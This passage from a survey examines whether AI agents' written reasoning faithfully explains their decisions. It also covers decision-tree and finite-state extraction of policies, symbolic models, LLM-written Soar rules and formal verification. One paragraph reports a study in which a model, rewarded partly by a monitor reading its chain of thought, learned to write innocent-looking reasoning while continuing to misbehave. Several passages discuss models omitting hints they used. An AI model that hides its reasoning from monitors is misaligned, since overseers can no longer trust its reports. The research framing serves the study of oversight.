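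| Completeness | The text includes every decisive factor, such as a bias towards one airline |
| Soundness | The steps follow proper standards of reasoning, for example by comparing the prices correctly |

To meet these requirements, an explanation has to include the factors that made a critical difference and correctly describe how they relate to one another, but it doesn't have to describe every internal operation.

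They argue that existing chains of thought often fail at least one requirement. An unmentioned hint violates completeness and often causal dependence, and a silently corrected error violates soundness and causal relevance. They expect such failures to persist because a transformer does many things in parallel, as in the two-path addition described earlier, while a text can follow only one line of reasoning at a time. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for this cause comes from small models.

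The first three requirements fit the meaning of "faithful" well, but the fourth, soundness, does not. The eight-puzzle agent's trace accurately recorded a poor judgement, and a trace that improved the judgement would have been less faithful. Barez and colleagues seem inconsistent about this. They write that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly, but then call all four requirements jointly necessary.

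They also argue that people rely on these texts too readily. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 research papers about chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 per cent, the method or the safety argument depended on the text being a true account of the model's computation. The share was 40 per cent for medical papers (14 of 35) and 38 per cent for papers on autonomous systems (14 of 37). The 2025 version of their paper, *Cot Is Not Explainability*, reported 63 per cent for autonomous systems (17 of 27), so the results for individual fields are rough.

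One objection is that people don't meet this standard either. Barez and colleagues reply that a doctor's or lawyer's account can be checked against documents and other evidence, and that researchers can inspect a model's internal activity in a way that nobody may inspect a person's thoughts. This access makes a higher standard feasible for models. An agent's account can also be checked against outside evidence, because its actions are logged. If the flight agent writes that it compared four airlines, a reader can check the log to see whether it searched for them.

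### Useful evidence without a full explanation

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiments count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other tests. Models also mentioned hints far more often when they had a larger budget for reasoning, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings.

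They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the text even when the model never mentions it. Suppose a note in the flight agent's prompt recommends airline A, and the agent then writes three sentences about the disadvantages of flight B. Those sentences may really lead to the booking, but someone who reads them still won't learn about the note, which is probably what the reader would most want to know. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that leaving out a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful.

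METR makes the more practical case that written reasoning can reveal the use of a clue even when the model doesn't acknowledge it. It gave a language model the problem and the solving model's reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the solving model had used one. This detector caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, which models often failed to acknowledge. Reasoning that skips most of the mathematics and still reaches a correct answer is evidence that the model used a clue.

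Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for communication and monitoring, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A developer checking whether an agent is doing something suspicious can learn a lot from an incomplete chain of thought, but a passenger who wants to know why the agent rejected the direct flight needs the actual reason. For that purpose, the text has to pass a test such as changing the prices and running the agent again.

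The written reasoning may also become less useful if developers train on it. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a model's reward depended partly on a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to write innocent-looking text while continuing to misbehave.

### Why the results differ between models and measures

Published figures for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the measure matters. Each of these is a rate at which the model acknowledged hints:

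| Study and method | Rate |
|---|---|
| Chua and Evans, a black square beside the suggested option | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, planted answers | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, the figure for prompt hints that Barez and colleagues quote | 59% |
| *Lie to Me*, rated by a language model | 74.8% |
| *Lie to Me*, keywords in the reasoning text | 95.5% |

The first figure comes from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), in which the best model without special training for reasoning mentioned the square only 3 per cent of the time. The studies used different questions and hints, so the table can't show which figure is right. Even within *Lie to Me*, two methods of classifying the same responses gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. Their results differed most for hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

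Findings on the effect of model size appear to conflict. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models were less faithful on most tasks, and Boppana and colleagues found less performative reasoning in small versions of DeepSeek-R1. But in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup task, the stated steps had more influence on the larger model's answers. In Qwen3-1.7B, the swap produced the predicted answer 68 per cent of the time with two lookups but 30 per cent with six, while in Qwen3-4B the rate stayed between 75 and 79 per cent.

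The likely explanation is that these studies measure different things. A larger model more often knows the answer to an ordinary exam question already, so it has less need of written reasoning. No model can know the answer in advance when the question is a chain of invented names, and the larger model is better at using what it has written. Du and colleagues' results fit the first half of this explanation. The share of responses that were likely to be correct from the first step rose from 25 per cent in their smallest model to 39 per cent in their largest.

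Most of these experiments used questions with one short answer, whereas an agent may make dozens of tool calls and has to respond to observations it couldn't have predicted. That should make it harder for the agent to settle on an action in advance, but it also gives the agent more text to overlook. A newer model may also be able to do a task without writing out the steps that its predecessor had to write, so developers would have to test the new model's reasoning again even if the old model's was faithful.

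## Can a neural agent be given explicit, traceable steps?

A developer can try to supply explicit steps instead of searching for them in a trained network. One option is to replace the network with a readable program that imitates it. Another is to run a symbolic model beside the network and use it to interpret what the network does. A third is to use a language model to write knowledge for a symbolic agent, which then makes the decisions. Each approach makes part of the process readable, but they differ in which part stays opaque.

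### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. The tests it used to reach a decision are a trace of that decision.

Training a tree directly through rewards is difficult, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train it to imitate a network that already plays well. Fitting a tree to recordings of the network isn't enough. Sooner or later the tree makes a small mistake and ends up in a situation that the network never got into, with no example of what to do there. Their method, VIPER, therefore works in a loop:

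1. The current policy plays several games. In the first round this is the network, and after that it is the latest tree.
2. For every situation that came up, the program records the action that the network would choose.
3. It adds these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. It draws a training set from all the examples, favouring situations where a wrong action would be costly, and fits a new tree.
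5. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performed best.

The weight of a situation in step 4 is

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of following the network's policy and the second term is the value of the worst available action. If the network always picks the action with the highest value, this is the formula that HIGHLIGHTS uses to find important moments.

For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that got the maximum score of 21. Without the weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. No tree in this comparison was more than 16 questions deep, so a person could follow any single decision but could hardly follow the whole tree. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the neural network.

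In Pong, the tree and the network receive different inputs. The network receives the screen image, whereas the tree receives seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, that another program has extracted from the image. The tree therefore can't show how the network gets from pixels to an action.

Agents with equal scores can also behave differently. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a formal check showed that it could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth. The original network did not have this fault. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses. They had no such proof for the network, which may have other faults.

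A copy that matches the network on most single actions can still be likely to diverge from it over a long run. If it matches 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of 200 steps without a disagreement is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Even complete agreement wouldn't show that the two choose their actions in the same way. A decision tree given only the positions of the discs could learn all seven moves of the mechanical Tower of Hanoi player, but it would choose them by those positions, while the player goes by whether the move is odd- or even-numbered.

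All this matters much less if the tree replaces the network, because the trace then comes from the agent that acts. But the tree may perform worse. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's trees do badly when a tree can't approximate the network well. Some researchers avoid copying a network by training a tree from the start, but the methods for this that the paper reviews can't use ordinary neural networks.

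### Turning a network's memory into a list of states

A recurrent network's action can depend on earlier observations, which a tree that uses only the current one would not capture. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert such networks into finite-state machines. Each machine has a list of states, each with an action, and a table that gives the next state for every pair of current state and observation.

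The network's memory consists of continuous numbers, so it has no list of distinct states. The researchers train a small second network to pass the memory through units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and then reconstruct the original numbers. They train another for the observations and insert both networks into the agent. Each combination of −1s, 0s and 1s that occurs during play counts as a state. A standard algorithm then merges states that have the same effects.

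On small artificial tasks where Koul and colleagues knew the correct machine, the method usually recovered it exactly. In Pong, it reduced about 370 states to three without lowering the score. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to 423 at best. After clearing the first wall of bricks, the player has to press a button to continue. The copy never pressed it, because the second network had poorly reconstructed this moment, which was rare but worth hundreds of points.

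In the three-state Pong machine, the current observation alone determines the next state. Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy reacts only to the current screen and doesn't need its memory.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging equivalent states in such machines groups together scenes that a person would consider quite different, so they worked with the full machines instead. They looked for decision points, the states from which the next step depends on the observation. One Pong machine had 384 states but only two decision points. When the researchers removed all but one branch at each, the agent still scored 21, although it was now playing a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen. The same was true in all seven Atari games they studied, including a Pac-Man machine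 with 43 decision points.

One perfect Pong player reacts to the screen without using memory, and another plays from memory without using the screen. Both are possible because these versions of the games are deterministic. The same actions always lead to the same pictures, so the current picture and the current place in the sequence carry the same information. The pruned machine shows that the agent didn't need the screen to win, but the original network may still have used it. To find out, a researcher could change the ball's path during a game and see whether the network responds.

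### A symbolic model beside the network

A symbolic model can also run alongside a neural network. In *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues paired an ACT-R model with a neural agent that plays a very small StarCraft II game. The agent has to reach one of two beacons, and the orange one is worth more than the green one. It always clicks on the orange beacon if there is one. This fails when the green beacon lies directly in the way. An expert would go around it, but the agent runs into it and gets the smaller reward, which ends the round.

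The researchers wanted to know whether the agent recognised that green was in the way. They filled the ACT-R model's memory with scenes from 50 games. Each entry contained a description of the scene, the action an expert would take, and the activity of 256 units in the agent's network. For each new scene, the model retrieved the entry whose 256 activity values were closest to those for the new scene and predicted the action stored with it.

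| Scene | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Green only | 99.95% |
| Orange only | About 89% |
| Both, with green out of the way | 49.04% |
| Both, with green in the way | 36.04% |
| All scenes | 70.09% |

The model predicts the agent's behaviour poorly, whereas the rule "click orange if it is there, otherwise green" would have been right every time. But Somers and colleagues were more interested in where the model failed. Using the network's activity, it predicted that the agent would go around in 64 per cent of the blocked scenes and 51 per cent of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished between them. They concluded that the agent has no concept of "blocking", rather than having the concept but not knowing how to go around. A plot of the same activity also showed the two kinds of scene overlapping.

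This kind of result is useful because it can help people avoid explaining an agent in terms of a concept it doesn't represent. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 256 units help choose the type of action, such as a click, while another part of the network chooses where on the screen to click, and information about an obstacle could well be there. The researchers also didn't change the network's activity to see what happened.

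The ACT-R model produces a readable trace, but its most important line only identifies the entry that matched most closely. A reader still can't tell why that entry's 256 numbers resemble the current ones.

### Letting a language model write the rules

Symbolic agents have a different problem: people have to write the agents' knowledge by hand. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) had GPT-4 do part of this work. GPT-4 took a puzzle in plain English and wrote down the states, the operators and some advice on searching. A person then coded the result in Soar, which solved the puzzle.

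The researchers tried six versions of the water-jug puzzle, in which the solver has to measure out an exact amount with unmarked jugs. In one version, one jug held four quarts and the other held nine gallons. GPT-4 missed the mixed units when it had to write the whole specification at once, but handled them correctly when a series of prompts led it through the analysis and made it review its work. Another version replaced water with an invented form of energy on an alien spaceship, and the specification was again good enough for Soar. The study gives no overall success rate, and the researchers generally ran each version only once.

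With jugs of 9 and 17 units and a target of 5, the advice on searching reduced Soar's search from over two million decisions to about 15,000. But some of the advice was wrong. The model often discouraged moves that reduce the amount in a jug, although most interesting versions of the puzzle require pouring water away.

In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead of a human coder to write Soar rules. Soar runs the rules, and a second language model reads the trace and suggests improvements. The cycle then repeats, with the best rules so far as examples. The researchers tested this on 100 water-jug problems with Gemini and Qwen models, and counted a run as a failure if it reached 500,000 decisions without a solution.

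| Source of the rules | Problems solved | Average decisions when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules written by hand | 84% | 27,019 |
| Language model, no example | 0% | – |
| Language model, shown the handwritten rules | 55% (Gemini), 66% (Qwen) | 20,344 and 20,670 |
| Full system | 86% (Gemini), 91% (Qwen) | 14 and 16 |

The shortest possible solutions average about eight decisions. The full system solved only slightly more problems than the handwritten rules, so its main advantage was needing far less search. It had a head start because its first example was the handwritten rule set. Without the second model's feedback, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points and the search again became thousands of times longer than necessary.

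Soar can trace every decision these rules produce. For jugs of 4 and 9 litres and a target of 2, for example, the generated rules favour filling the smaller jug and discourage emptying the larger one. The trace would show exactly when either preference decided a choice, but not why emptying the larger jug is a bad idea. An engineer can follow a chunk back to the rule firings behind it, but this rule came from a language model's weights and can't be traced that way. The second model's comments give some reasons, which may be good, but they are only as trustworthy as anything else a language model writes about its reasons.

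The language model is still opaque, but it no longer makes the decision. It writes the rule beforehand, and a person can read, test and delete it. The bad advice about pouring water away would be much easier to spot in a list of rules than in the weights of a network that solved the puzzles directly.

Language models can also translate rules from one architecture to another. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT translate a simple counting model between ACT-R and Soar, with six attempts in each direction.

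| Direction | Initial syntax errors | Average rounds of correction | Success after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R to Soar | 67% | 2.5 | 100% |
| Soar to ACT-R | 72% | 2.2 | 100% |

The final column reflects human expertise as well as ChatGPT's, because experts diagnosed the errors and told ChatGPT what to fix. A counting model is also about as simple as a cognitive model can be.

Translating an agent from one architecture to another can preserve its behaviour but change its trace. Soar creates substates automatically, whereas an ACT-R version needs extra rules to do the same job, so two models that count equally well may produce different step-by-step traces.

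### How much of Soar do language agents have?

Many developers let the language model make the decisions but organise the software around it like a cognitive architecture. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general design for this, called CoALA. A CoALA agent has a working memory and long-term memories for events, facts and skills. In each cycle, it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

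CoALA is based on a comparison between language models and rule systems. A rule turns one piece of text into another, and a language model can continue a text X in many ways:

X → X Yᵢ, with probability P(Yᵢ | X)

The model therefore behaves like a huge set of rules, one of which fires at random according to these probabilities. As Sumers and colleagues acknowledge, the main drawback is that people can read the conditions of an ordinary rule but not the billions of weights that determine the probabilities.

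The design can still improve the record. Suppose the flight-booking agent has to list its options and score each one, and ordinary software then picks the highest score. If flight A gets 0.8 and flight B gets 0.6, the log shows both options and correctly explains why A was selected. Only the origin of the scores is hidden, much as it is with utilities in ACT-R. But many agents don't work this way. In CoALA's terms, the widely used ReAct design only proposes an action, so its log may not contain any alternatives. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, also evaluates and selects.

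Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compare the details of ten older architectures with eight general-purpose agent frameworks and 42 more specialised systems. Their findings, together with those of Sumers and colleagues, give a fairly clear picture of what has carried over from Soar:

| In Soar | Closest equivalent in language agents | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
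| Working memory | Text and variables that the software keeps between model calls | A fixed meaning, since the next model call has to interpret the text |
| Preferences and a fixed decision procedure | Scores for several options, as in Tree of Thoughts | Readable rules behind the scores |
| Impasses | PALADIN sorts tool errors by type and looks up a remedy | A substate that opens because of the type of failure |
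| Substates | Shepherd can branch, undo and replay a run | A defined result that passes back to the main task |
| Chunking | Voyager saves working programs as skills; Reflexion saves lessons from failures | Conditions traced from the reasoning behind the result |

Most of these parts exist somewhere, but Fan and Lan found no system that connects them as Soar does, with a specific kind of impasse leading to a protected substate and then to a new rule. They reviewed only selected systems up to July 2026, and a single coder rated them provisionally, so the review may have missed such a system.

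The missing impasse is probably the biggest loss for explanation. If two flights are equally good, a Soar trace shows the tie. A language model will usually name one of them, and it can easily add a reason. Some systems come closer to Soar. KnowNo, for instance, asks a person for help when it is too uncertain, but the request records only that the agent was unsure, not which piece of knowledge would have settled the choice.

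### What a formal proof guarantees

Once an agent's steps are explicit, a program called a model checker can test whether a stated property holds on every path the agent could take. The program works from a description of the agent as a set of states and transitions.

Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, prepare three small Soar and ACT-R models for this kind of check. In the simplest, an agent eats if it is hungry and drinks if it is thirsty, and eating comes first. There are only four possible situations, so the check is easy to do by hand:

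```
hungry and thirsty --eat--> thirsty only --drink--> neither: stop
hungry only --eat--> neither: stop
```

From every starting state, the agent stops after at most two actions, and it never drinks while it is hungry. For larger models, a computer has to check these properties. For example, a water-jug model in ACT-R may loop, and a check for guaranteed stopping would reveal this fault.

The researchers translated the models by hand for a checker called nuXmv but didn't run the automatic check. Their study therefore shows that such models can be put into a form suitable for checking, but it doesn't prove anything about the models themselves. They describe earlier projects that went further, including one that searched ACT-R models for deadlocks and another that automatically converted Soar agents for nuXmv.

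A proof applies only to the description that the checker receives. This translation leaves out Soar's chunking and ACT-R's random memory retrieval, and it simplifies ACT-R's utilities. The ACT-R version of the eating model eats first because the eating rule has a higher utility. If the utilities are noisy, the real model will sometimes drink first, even though the simplified version never does. A proof about a Soar agent may also no longer hold after the agent learns a new chunk.

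Even a valid proof about an agent's behavior may not explain a particular action. For example, a proof that the agent always eats before it drinks may not identify the rule that made it eat this morning. A trace of this morning's run would identify the rule, but it couldn't show that the agent will do the same tomorrow. Proof comes closest to explanation when it fails, because the checker can then usually print a sequence of steps that violates the property. Bastani and colleagues used such a counterexample to find the region where their Pong decision tree was choosing badly, and then repaired the tree.
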